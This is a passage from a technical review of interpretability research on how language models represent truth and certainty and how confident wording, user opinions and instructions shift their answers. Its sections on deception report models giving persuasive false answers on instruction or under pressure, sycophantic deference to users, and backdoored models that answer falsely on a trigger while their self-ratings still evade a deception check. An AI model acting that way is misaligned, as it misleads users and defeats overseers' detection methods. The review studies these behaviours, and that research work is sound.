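where θ·x measures how far x lies along the direction. This formula turns log-odds into a probability, so θ·x looks like a ready-made measurement of E. Its scale is arbitrary, though. Doubling θ doubles every value of θ·x without any change in the model, so a shift of 1.5 on a probe need not match a shift of 1.5 in the graphs.

Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on one set of statements also worked on other sets. When they moved a false statement's activations along the probe's direction, the model became more likely to call the statement true. The second result is important because a probe alone shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

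### What else a probe can measure

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training statements, which may not be truth. Schouten and colleagues review several objections to truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that their probes' outputs also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that two early kinds of probe failed on negated statements, even when the training data included negations. They also argued that a probe could pick up a related property, such as how commonly people believe a claim.

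Another early method, which needs no labels, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Farquhar and others (2023) proved that for any probe this method finds, an arbitrary probe meets the training objective equally well. In their experiments, such methods failed when truth was not the most prominent feature of the text.

According to Ravfogel and colleagues, models encode whether a statement is consistent with most of the training examples. On that account, a measure of the model's own estimate would be correct to score a widespread myth as true.

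Style is a more serious problem for a study of tone. If the true statements in a probe's training set sound more assertive than the false ones, θ will partly measure assertiveness, and "definitely" will raise the probe's reading even if the model's estimate stays the same. A researcher could prevent this by training the probe on equal numbers of hedged and emphatic versions of both true and false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues' small models learned to separate true from false without stylistic cues, which is some reassurance.

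### Earlier sentences move the reading

Schouten and colleagues gave versions of Llama 2 and OLMo a premise followed by a hypothesis, and took probe readings at the hypothesis. In one example, the premise described a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis was that the children are wet. Each prompt also labelled the premise "correct" or "incorrect".

On school science questions, one probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave hypotheses an average reading of 0.50 with no premise, 0.92 after a supporting premise, and 0.10 after a contradicting one. So a statement in the prompt can change the probe's reading for a related claim, as the phrasing-as-evidence graph requires.

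Unrelated text also moved the probes' readings. Schouten and colleagues divided the change caused by an irrelevant premise by the change caused by the relevant one. A ratio of 0 is ideal, and 1 means both premises had the same effect. For probes trained on hypotheses alone, the ratio was often close to 1, even when the premise was a string of random characters. For probes trained with premises present, it was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. If random characters can move a reading this far, a shift after "definitely" could come from adding a word, regardless of its meaning.

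The probes also responded weakly to the label on the premise. For picture descriptions, where the model had no prior knowledge to use, a similar probe read 0.90 after a supporting premise labelled correct and 0.81 after the same premise labelled incorrect. Since this probe responded weakly even to "incorrect", which reverses a statement, it would probably have missed a difference in tone such as "might be", which only weakens one. It was trained only on affirmed premises and may have learned to ignore the label.

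The instruction-tuned version of OLMo depended more on this label in its later layers than the untuned version did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent what the prompt asserts as true, even against its own assessment. If so, tuning could strengthen the effect of the prompt's wording on E.

They then moved the activations of affirmed premises in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 along the direction towards "false". The readings for hypotheses that followed from those premises fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and the readings for contradicted hypotheses rose. The position of one statement along this direction therefore influences the position of the next, from which they conclude that truth directions are causal mediators. This supports the part of the phrasing-as-evidence graph in which E affects what the model concludes, but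 they did not test the arrow from confident wording to E.

Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger (2026), cited in Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), found that when two language models worked together on a task, one model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition is true.

### Changing what a model says without changing the reading

A prompt can also greatly change what a model says while barely changing the truth reading. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, some of them generic types. They tested the models on claims now known to be false that the character would have accepted, such as, for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether exists. They scaled the truth reading so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

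Prompting alone made Llama identify as the character every time. Fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers made it adopt the character's outlook more fully, but raised the reading for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended these beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also accept.

Heavier training had a larger effect. A method designed to instil a character raised the reading by 0.12, and the model then defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. The largest rise, 0.28, was for claims that denied atrocities or endorsed the people responsible for them. It came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general.

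These results roughly fit the common-source graph, where a guess about the speaker changes the answer and E stays equal to K. However, the characters' beliefs scored slightly higher than comparable false claims that they would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues varied the model's role, not the confidence of a claim, and they acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

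### When the reading follows the answer

Tran's experiment shows why the timing of the measurement matters. He asked several open models short factual questions and trained a probe on their activations to predict whether the first answer was correct. He then sent a second message and applied the frozen probe to the new answer.

On 81 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong answer and kept it when asked again, yet the probe's reading rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this rise came from testing the probe on its training questions, but the reading also rose by 0.32 on questions not used in training. Tran concludes that the reading follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth.

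The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The probe's reading also rose when Qwen switched to the right answer and fell when the user talked it out of a right answer, as expected if the probe tracks truth. The probe may track truth imperfectly and score any repeated answer higher, because it was trained only on first answers. The result also held on unseen questions for only two of the six models tested this way, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Tran did not alter the models' internal states, so the evidence is correlational.

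A probe should read E before the model commits to an answer. Otherwise the reading could rise because confident wording changed the answer and the model then settled on it, which would make the separate-effects graph look like the phrasing-as-evidence graph.

A second measure in the same experiment supports the separate-effects graph. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". When a user's challenge changed the model's answer from right to wrong, this probability fell by an average of 0.85. The model gave the user's answer but rated it as probably false. After the challenge, this self-rating also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probe did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the self-rating scored 0.85 before the challenge and 0.86 after, while the probe fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

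This finding is based on about 30 switched answers from one model. It also depends on the user's message still being in the prompt when the model rates its answer. Without that message, a low rating would show only that the model's stored knowledge counts against the new answer.

Tran tested some hedged wording. When the user wrote "I think it's" and named the right answer, Qwen went from wrong to right on 29.5% of questions. The average across all phrasings that named the right answer was 27.5%, so the hedge did not make the correction less effective. Naming an answer did matter, since messages that named none corrected only 2.6%. Tran did not compare the probe's readings for hedged and unhedged messages.

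### Where a user's opinion displaces the learned answer

*When Truth Is Overridden* traces how a user's wrong opinion takes over inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. For each option x in a four-way question, they computed

score(x) = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

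so that the layer's favourite option gets 1 and its least favoured gets 0.

With no opinion in the prompt, Llama favored the correct answer from about layer 16 onwards. When the user stated a wrong opinion, that preference never became strong, and by about layer 19 Llama favored the user's answer. The opinion therefore seems to have prevented the correct preference from forming, so "overridden" is slightly misleading.

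This pattern fits either graph. An answer option's score can rise because the model's estimate has changed or because the model is copying the letter from the prompt. The logit lens may also exaggerate how late the competition occurs. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) applied it to the same Llama model on a different task and found almost no signal in the first 15 layers and an unexplained jump in the last layer. They note that the method may be unreliable for larger models.

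The researchers also tried activation patching, a form of interchange intervention. They saved Llama's activations at layer 32 from a run without the user's opinion and inserted them into a run with it. Agreement with the user fell by 36%. The reverse swap raised agreement to 47% on prompts that contained no opinion. This confirms that the activations at layer 32 determine the answer, but it is the model's last layer, so anything that affects the answer has to pass through it. A swap at an earlier layer, before the answer has formed, would give better evidence about E.

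Models agreed more when a user introduced an opinion with "I believe" than with "they believe", by an average of 13.6% across seven models, and the first-person version changed the late layers more. Neither version sounds surer than the other, so the difference comes from who holds the opinion.

The other comparison produced the null result for claimed expertise. The researchers explain it by saying that models don't encode the user's expertise, because the activations for beginner, intermediate and advanced users overlap. But their figures suggest a weak encoding, since the levels furthest apart in expertise also had the least similar activations. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.997 between intermediate and advanced users, 0.934 between beginners and intermediates, and 0.903 between beginners and advanced users. These differences may still be too small to change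 an answer.

This null result is compatible with the large effects of outside sources, such as domain experts, in other experiments. Here, every user claimed some level of familiarity with a field, and only the level and the field varied, while the other experiments compared different kinds of source. The model may discount credentials that users claim for themselves, but this can't fully explain the result, because the researchers also described experts in the third person, and the activations still grouped by pronoun and not by expertise.

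### Recalled facts against copied text

A model can also repeat a claim from the prompt by simply copying it, with no change in E, its internal estimate of truth. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" for the model to complete. GPT-2 usually copied the false claim and recalled the fact only 4% of the time.

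Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the word the model is about to predict. Ortu and colleagues found several heads in GPT-2 that promoted the copied word, "Google", and two that accounted for about 70% of the opposition to it. Those two attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, rather than promoting the recalled fact, "Apple". Multiplying their attention to "Google" by 5 raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

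Two replications in 2025 reproduced the main results and narrowed the interpretation. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the true statement in the prompt instead of the false one. When they multiplied the heads' attention by 10, both models repeated the true statement less than 70% of the time. Strengthening the heads should not have lowered this rate if they suppressed only false statements. The heads seem to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true.

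Both replications found that many of the original prompts gave the answer away. In the set used for GPT-2, 62% of the subjects contained the answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007" in a prompt about who makes the product. When the heads were strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the factual answer on 71% of these prompts and 23% of the rest. Dotsinski and colleagues also questioned the claim that models store the fact at the subject's position, because it did not hold for Pythia or for prompts without such hints.

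The specialised heads were much harder to find in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two heads that most favoured the fact and, separately, disabled the one that most favoured copying, but the share of factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%. The mechanism may be spread over more heads in Llama, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

This work helps to explain why naming a wrong option, even with a hedge, can shift a model's answers so much. Copying lets the prompt affect the answer without going through E, as the separate-effects graph requires. The graph also requires confident wording to strengthen this effect, but the evidence for that is weak. When Campregher and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with phrases such as "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true", the important heads still favoured the same answers, and their strength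 varied only a little.

Dotsinski and colleagues tried words such as "Review", "Verify" and "Assess", none of which expresses a speaker's certainty about the claim. GPT-2 gave the factual answer 1.9% of the time after "Review" and 6.4% after "Assess", a gap of 1.3 in log-odds. Turning the second sentence into a question had a larger effect. It raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 50%, or 2.9 in log-odds, though on a somewhat different set of prompts.

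*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder and others, 2025), which Du and colleagues cite, identifies a subspace of a model's activations that controls how much the model relies on its context. This subspace would be a natural place to look for the weight w in the weighting graph. If "definitely" moved the activations one way along it and "might be" moved them the opposite way, confident wording would be setting the weight on the claim.

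### Wording and truth crossed, but for a different question

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten models prompts such as "I am certain that X. Do I am certain that X?", using 500 true claims, 500 false ones and 18 expressions of belief. The right answer is always "yes", because the question is whether the user believes X, not whether X is true.

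The models said "yes" more often when X was true than when it was false, by 49 percentage points for "am certain", 28 for "believe" and 50 for "vaguely remember". The gap did not steadily grow or shrink as the wording became more confident. For "seriously doubt", the models said "yes" 14 points more often when X was false.

Nguyen and Salim attribute the gap to task confusion, in which the model checks whether X is true when it should only report the user's belief. They tested this by instructing models either to fact-check the claim or not to. Without either instruction, the models confirmed beliefs in false claims 48% of the time for four positive expressions, including "believe" and "am certain". The instruction to fact-check lowered this to 37%, and the instruction not to raised it to 81%. The instruction not to fact-check also raised the rate for true claims, from 86% to 95%. In log-odds,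 it shrank the gap between true and false claims only from 1.9 to 1.4, so the truth of X still influenced the answers considerably.

One result seems to conflict with the phrasing-as-evidence graph. In the five largest models, the rate of "yes" for false claims stayed high when the user was 0% to 80% confident but fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was "100% confident". If certainty had raised E, a model checking X should have said "yes" more often. But a claim of complete certainty may prompt a fact-check, whereas "80% confident" draws attention to the user's state of mind. The wording would then change which question the model answers, so the drop would not show how certainty affects E.

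For false claims, attention to the claim was higher when the model failed to confirm the belief than when it confirmed it, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten models. To test whether this attention affected the answers, the researchers added a negative number to the attention scores between the answer and the claim. Adding −2 multiplies the claim's raw weight by about 0.14, so a claim with 20% of a head's attention would be left with about 3%.

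In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised correct confirmations from 74% to 82%. Accuracy fell by only one point on a control task that asked whether X was true, so the model had not just become more inclined to say "yes". None of the other nine models improved by more than about one point, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse on both tasks. Attention to the claim is therefore a cause of the error in Llama 3.1 8B, but changing it does little to correct the error in the other models.

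### Which studies varied how sure a claim sounds

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did the claim sound more or less sure? | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schouten and colleagues | Relevant and irrelevant premises, labelled correct or incorrect | No | Truth readings |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | The model's role and training | No | Truth readings and answers |
| Tran | Follow-up messages, with or without an answer | In a few messages | Truth readings and answers, but no readings by tone |
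| *When Truth Is Overridden* | Whether a user had an opinion, their expertise and the pronoun | No | Preferences between answers |
| Ortu and colleagues and the two replications | False and true statements, framing words, sentence structure | No | Copied and recalled words |
| Nguyen and Salim | 18 expressions, true and false claims | Yes | Reports of the user's belief |

None of these studies measured a truth direction while varying tone. To do both, a researcher could train a probe on true and false claims, each worded both confidently and tentatively, and then show the model "I think Sydney is the capital" or "I'm sure Sydney is the capital". The researcher would then apply the probe to a neutral restatement, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", placed after the user's sentence and before any answer from the model.

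The result needs a control, because irrelevant text also moves these readings. Suppose "I'm sure" raises the reading for Sydney by 0.9 in log-odds compared with "I think". The researcher would make the same change in an unrelated sentence, such as one about a museum's opening hours, and take the Sydney reading again. If it rises by 0.5 there too, only 0.4 is due to the confident wording of the claim about Sydney. This remainder should be positive under the phrasing-as-evidence graph and zero under the separate-effects graph.

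A remainder of zero would be weak evidence that confident wording leaves the model's internal estimate of truth (E) unchanged, since the probe might miss part of E. A positive remainder would show that the wording affects E, but showing that E in turn changes the answer requires setting E directly.

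## What decides how confident the model's own answers sound

For listeners to rely on the tone of a model's own answers, it should depend mainly on internal certainty:

stored knowledge → internal certainty → wording ← instructions and training habits

The arrow on the right covers everything else that shapes tone, such as system prompt instructions to be persuasive or human raters' preference for assertive answers. Internal certainty should also influence whether the model answers or abstains, and its stated confidence, which is the rating it gives when someone asks how sure it is.

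### A correlation near zero

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared how assertive a model sounds with how certain it is. Fourteen people rated 800 texts for assertiveness, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the ratings. The fine-tuned model's squared error was less than half that of earlier methods. The researchers then had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and score its certainty. GPT-4o rewrote each explanation twice, once to sound more assertive and once to sound less assertive, and 467 Americans rated samples of the originals and the rewrites.

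Predicted assertiveness correlated at 0.55 with people's ratings but at only 0.064 with the certainty score, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks that certainty has no direct effect on wording.

Suppose W = aC + H, where W is assertiveness, C is certainty, and H is everything else that affects tone and is unrelated to C. Then

correlation of C and W = a × (standard deviation of C) / (standard deviation of W)

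A small correlation can therefore mean that a is small or that H varies a lot. The researchers made H vary by rewriting explanations to a prescribed tone, which is an intervention on W that cuts the arrow from C. Among the original explanations alone, the correlation was 0.154. If the rewriting only made assertiveness 2.4 times as spread out, that would be enough to lower the correlation to 0.064. In a separate comparison on the political statements, without the rewrites, the correlation was 0.3.

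The certainty score raises another problem. Ghafouri and colleagues describe it, when checking its calibration, as the predicted probability that the statement is true. If the same score went into the correlations, a firm verdict of "false" counted as low certainty. A model that matched its tone perfectly to how far this probability was from 50% would sound equally sure at 3% and at 97%. If the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the correlation between its tone and the score would be zero.

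Causes can also cancel out. A disputed statement might lower a model's certainty but also prompt a longer, more combative explanation. Whatever the reason, the figure of 0.064 means that someone reading this mixture of texts could have learned almost nothing about the score from the tone.

### What a hedge reveals

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. To test this, Liu and Cohan calculated what each epistemic marker means in terms of the model's own certainty:

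marker internal confidence = average internal certainty of the sentences that contain the marker

They did this for 13 models on 11 datasets, measuring internal certainty from repeated answers and counting the absence of a hedge as a marker. When a marker's value was applied to new questions from the same dataset, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Between datasets it was 0.12 to 0.29. For several models, the values rose and fell with accuracy on the dataset, so the same word signalled less certainty on harder tasks.

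Within a dataset, the markers' values were close together, with a standard deviation of 8% to 29% of their average. Most models ranked the markers in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the "no hedge" category, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Internal certainty seems to be more closely related to whether a model hedges than to which hedge it picks.

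The closeness of the values is weaker evidence against the arrow. Suppose 90% of a model's answers have a certainty of 0.9 and 10% have a certainty of 0.3. The model writes "perhaps" in 10% of the sure answers and 50% of the unsure ones, so low certainty makes the hedge five times as likely. But most answers with "perhaps" come from the much larger group of sure answers, so their average certainty is 0.69, against 0.87 for the rest. A reader needs these averages to infer certainty from a hedge, while measuring the arrow requires knowing how often the model hedges at each level of certainty.

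### Steering expressed doubt

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, intervened on the model's internals to change its wording. They sampled several answers to each trivia question and measured how much the answers differed in meaning (semantic uncertainty) and how much doubt they expressed, as scored by another language model (verbal uncertainty).

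They found a direction for expressed doubt, r, by subtracting averages, as other researchers did for truth directions. They took the model's activations at the end of each question, before any answer, and subtracted the average for the questions that led to the most confident answers from the average for those that led to the most doubtful ones. They then steered the model by adding r, multiplied by a number α, to its activations. A positive α made the answers of all three models they tested more doubtful, and a negative α made them less doubtful. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others.

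Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs expressed uncertainty. Their experiment shows that steering a model along this direction is enough to change its wording, but other directions might do the same. Without steering, the models rarely hedged unless they also refused, so the direction may partly represent declining to answer.

They next set α separately for each question, as semantic uncertainty minus verbal uncertainty, with a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum. Steering could therefore only make answers sound less certain. They applied it only to answers that a detector flagged as likely to be wrong. The share of questions where one kind of uncertainty was high and the other low fell by 28.4% on average across four models, for example from 41.7% to 21.7% in Mistral 7B and from 39.5% to 32.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%,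 but refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

Part of the gain may be unrelated to doubt and come simply from disturbing the activations. On one set of questions, steering Llama 3.1 8B in a random direction cut the mismatch from 35.1% to 26.7%, about half the improvement from steering along r, which cut it to 18.9%.

In this method, the researchers measure the model's uncertainty and then set its tone to match, so they create the causal link from certainty to wording themselves. This shows that wording can follow certainty, but the correlation before steering is a better guide to how closely it does so unaided. That correlation averaged 0.28 to 0.34 in the three smaller models and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B, well above the 0.064 for GPT-4's partly rewritten explanations.

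A measure of assertiveness may also combine several qualities. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model to predict the assertiveness ratings of 645 texts from the 2024 dataset (*LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*). The model's activations for the 25 most assertive texts formed two clusters, which they labelled emotional and logical. Removing the emotional component made the predictions worse for most kinds of text, while removing the logical one mainly affected the assertive texts in the logical cluster. The model predicted how assertive people find a text, so the experiment did not test factual accuracy.

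The split is tentative because it rests on only 25 texts and on clusters identified by eye. But expressions of certainty had only a minor influence on the predictions, so people may be rating forcefulness more than certainty. If so, a model's assertiveness score could vary widely while its certainty stayed the same.

### Where stated confidence comes from

When a model rates its own confidence, researchers don't have to interpret its tone. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B produces such ratings. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked for a confidence class such as "Almost certain".

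The model could work out the rating when the request arrives, by looking back at the question and answer. Alternatively, it could evaluate the answer as soon as the answer ends, and retrieve the result later. The test uses the line break immediately after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so at that point it has no information that a request for a rating will follow. Several interventions there changed the rating anyway:

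- Adding a high-confidence or low-confidence vector at the line break raised or lowered the rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering one token later had no effect.
- Replacing the answer's tokens with an average reduced the rating to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered part of it.
- Copying the line break's activations from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same.

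The researchers also stopped the last token before the rating from attending to the question and answer. This changed the rating no more often than a control did (about 10% of the time). In a shorter prompt, stopping that token from attending to the line break changed the rating about 21% of the time. So the model mostly retrieves an evaluation it has already made, though these effects are partial and it may also produce the rating in other ways.

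The model's confidence rating reflects more than its internal certainty. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variation in the rating. Intervening on the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, had no effect on the rating. The causal graph therefore needs another node between the finished answer and the rating.

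This order of events might also explain why tone and stated confidence differ. A model that begins with "It's definitely" sets its tone before it can evaluate the finished answer, while a model that adds "but I'm not sure" at the end could use that evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues did not test this, because no answer in their dataset contained a hedge.

### Whether certainty decides if a model answers

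A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this on multiple-choice questions about facts. The researchers first recorded the model's certainty when each question had four options, then added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, although one of the other options was always correct. Its earlier certainty predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty did. At a certainty of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

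To test causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector derived by comparing cases in which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with cases in which the two were close in probability. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. The accuracy of the answers the model did give fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

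The study attributes 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the policy that turns certainty into a choice. This division is less informative than it seems because a mediator that includes the probability of abstaining is almost the same as the outcome. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than every answer. The experiment shows that a direction in the activations controls whether the model abstains, but that direction could as easily represent a general reluctance to answer as doubt about a particular answer.

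Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for internal certainty, which was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.3 to 0.4. Gemma's activations just before its answer predicted both measures, whereas in the trivia experiment activations at the same position had almost no bearing on the confidence rating. The difference may arise because in a multiple-choice question the model has already processed every candidate answer by that point, while in an open question it has yet to produce one.

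### Instructions that change the delivery

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested the causal effect of instructions by varying content and delivery separately. They used five system prompts. The first simply asked for an answer, and the second asked for a factually correct answer delivered as persuasively as possible. The other three asked for a false answer. Of these, one asked for it to be stated plainly, one asked for it to seem honest, and one told the model to report the highest confidence it could justify.

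After each answer, the model gave two ratings from 0 to 1. Belief was how likely the answer was to be factually correct. Commitment was how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it was true.

Asking for a false answer lowered both ratings, but belief fell further. In Qwen3-32B, on scenarios about ethical choices, belief fell by 0.81 and commitment by 0.54. Asking for a falsehood that seemed honest instead of a plain one raised commitment in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, while belief changed by at most about 0.03. Demanding maximum confidence widened the gap, as these averages for deceptive answers to the same scenarios show:

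| Model | Commitment: honest-seeming → maximum confidence | Belief: honest-seeming → maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.438 → 0.850 | 0.073 → 0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.458 → 0.655 | 0.050 → 0.051 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.444 → 0.645 | 0.107 → 0.090 |

Commitment may have risen simply because the prompt asked for high confidence, but the same prompt left belief almost unchanged. Belief also stayed near 0.05, the lowest possible rating on the scale, when Qwen and GPT-OSS rated their false answers in a fresh conversation without the instruction to lie.

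Commitment is a self-report, not a measure of wording, but it seems to be linked to tone. In one blind test, answers with higher reported commitment tended to sound more confident to readers. In another, people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, and 78% of the time they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. Instructions can therefore make an answer sound more confident without changing the model's rating of its truth, much as phrasing does in the separate-effects graph.

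Training can do the same. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to choose unethical options in scenarios that mentioned neither deception nor confidence. On two other benchmarks, its commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.10, while its belief barely changed.

Models also gave deceptive answers without being asked for a falsehood, in scenarios that pressured them to mislead. For Qwen and GLM, average commitment was higher than average belief in these deceptive answers, though for GLM on one benchmark the gap was only 0.03 to 0.05. In honest answers, commitment was no higher than belief. Low belief could therefore help to detect deception, but it failed to do so with some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. When the trigger was a woman's name, average belief in the false answers was 0.84 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.87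 for Qwen2.5 72B.

### When stated confidence is highest on fabrications

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that self-rated confidence runs backwards. They asked models from four families, "How confident are you in this answer?", and measured how well the replies separated accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, so wrong answers outranked right ones about two times in three. Other studies found the opposite:

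| Study | Models | What the questions were about | What the model rated | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Anand | OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Mistral | Common facts, strange but true facts, invented names and events, unknowable things | How confident it was | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Trivia, each question with a real answer | Its confidence, as a class or a digit | 0.71 and 0.68 |
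| Asad and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash | Scenarios with pressure to mislead | How likely the answer was to be correct | 0.72 to 0.88, for honest against deceptive answers |

The questions are the most likely reason for the difference. Mason and Anand included questions about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, and the answers to these received the highest ratings. A few such questions can reverse the overall result. Suppose right answers outrank ordinary mistakes 70% of the time but outrank fabrications only 15% of the time. If two-thirds of the wrong answers are fabrications, the pooled AUC is 0.33, even though the ratings work well on ordinary trivia. Counting a sensible refusal such as "I can't know that" as a right answer also lowers the AUC if the model gives it low confidence.

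How the question is asked probably contributes as well. "How confident are you?" could mean how likely the answer is to be true or how firmly the model would defend it, and the two ratings diverged in the deception experiments. This can't be the whole explanation, because even Qwen's ratings of how firmly it would defend an answer separated its honest answers from its deceptive ones, with an AUC of about 0.73. Differences between models could also contribute, but the inversion appeared in four model families, including Qwen, which gave informative ratings in the deception study.

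Mason and Anand argue that training for fluent text does not teach a model to match its confidence to its accuracy. That explains why a fluent fabrication might get a high confidence rating, but not why Gemma's ratings on trivia were informative. An AUC of 0.30 is as informative as one of 0.70 if the reader treats high confidence as a sign of error, though that rule would fail on ordinary trivia.

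They also prove that a model that sees only the question can't always be honest. For example, suppose the question asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. If the study exists, the honest reply is its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the honest reply is to abstain. The model has the same probabilities for its replies in either case, so these two replies can't both have a probability above one half. But the proof assumes that the model itself is the same whether or not the study exists. In practice, if the study exists, the model may have learned about it in training. The theorem therefore matters most for facts too obscure for the model to have learned about.

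Using the model's probabilities instead of its ratings helps only partly. A measure of how spread out the probabilities were for each token separated accurate from inaccurate answers with an AUC of 0.757. It failed on invented citations, because the models produced these with higher certainty than real ones. In such cases, the wording could accurately reflect the model's internal certainty, and the fault would lie earlier in the causal graph, where that certainty doesn't reflect the truth.

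## Testing a causal graph by swapping internal states

To choose among the five graphs, a researcher has to set a variable, such as the model's internal estimate of truth (E), to a specific value and let the rest of the model run as usual. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to do this for any variable in a proposed graph.

### When a simple graph is a faithful account of a network

Anyone who has a language model's weights already has its full causal graph, since the weights fix how each activation depends on earlier ones. That graph is far too large to understand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a small graph with meaningful variables is a faithful simplification of it. Their test is whether the two match under intervention. Changing a variable in the small graph and changing the matching part of the network must give the same output:

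τ(N with change i, run on x) = G with change τ(i), run on τ(x)

Here N is the network, G is the small graph, and τ translates the network's states, changes and inputs into the graph's variables.

In practice, the change is usually an interchange intervention on two prompts, a base and a source. The researcher copies part of the network's state from the source run into the base run, and gives the matching variable in the graph its source value. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree:

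IIA = (1/n) × Σ [N(base, part from source) = G(base, variable from source)]

The sum covers n pairs, and the bracket is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

Swapping internal states can distinguish causal graphs that give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One graph checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Another stores the first object and does everything else in a single step. Both graphs always give the right answer, but they predict different outputs when a researcher swaps their intermediate values. After swaps, the network's outputs matched the predictions of the graph with two comparisons up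 to 100% of the time. They matched those of the graph that stores the first object about 50% of the time, which is chance.

### Distributed alignment search

To run a swap, a researcher must know which part of the network corresponds to the variable, and that part may not be a particular set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. It answers "true" when its two hidden units add up to more than 1.8, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. For the base (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94. Copying the first unit from the source (1, 1) changes −0.34 to 0.60, which makes the sum 1.54. The network therefore answers "false", although the algorithm predicts "true" because both inputs should now be 1. If the researcher rotates the units back by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one input,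 and swapping the first coordinate gives "true".

Distributed alignment search learns the rotation:

1. Choose a graph and a variable in it, such as E.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
3. Start with a random rotation R of the activations there, and let the first k rotated coordinates stand for the variable.
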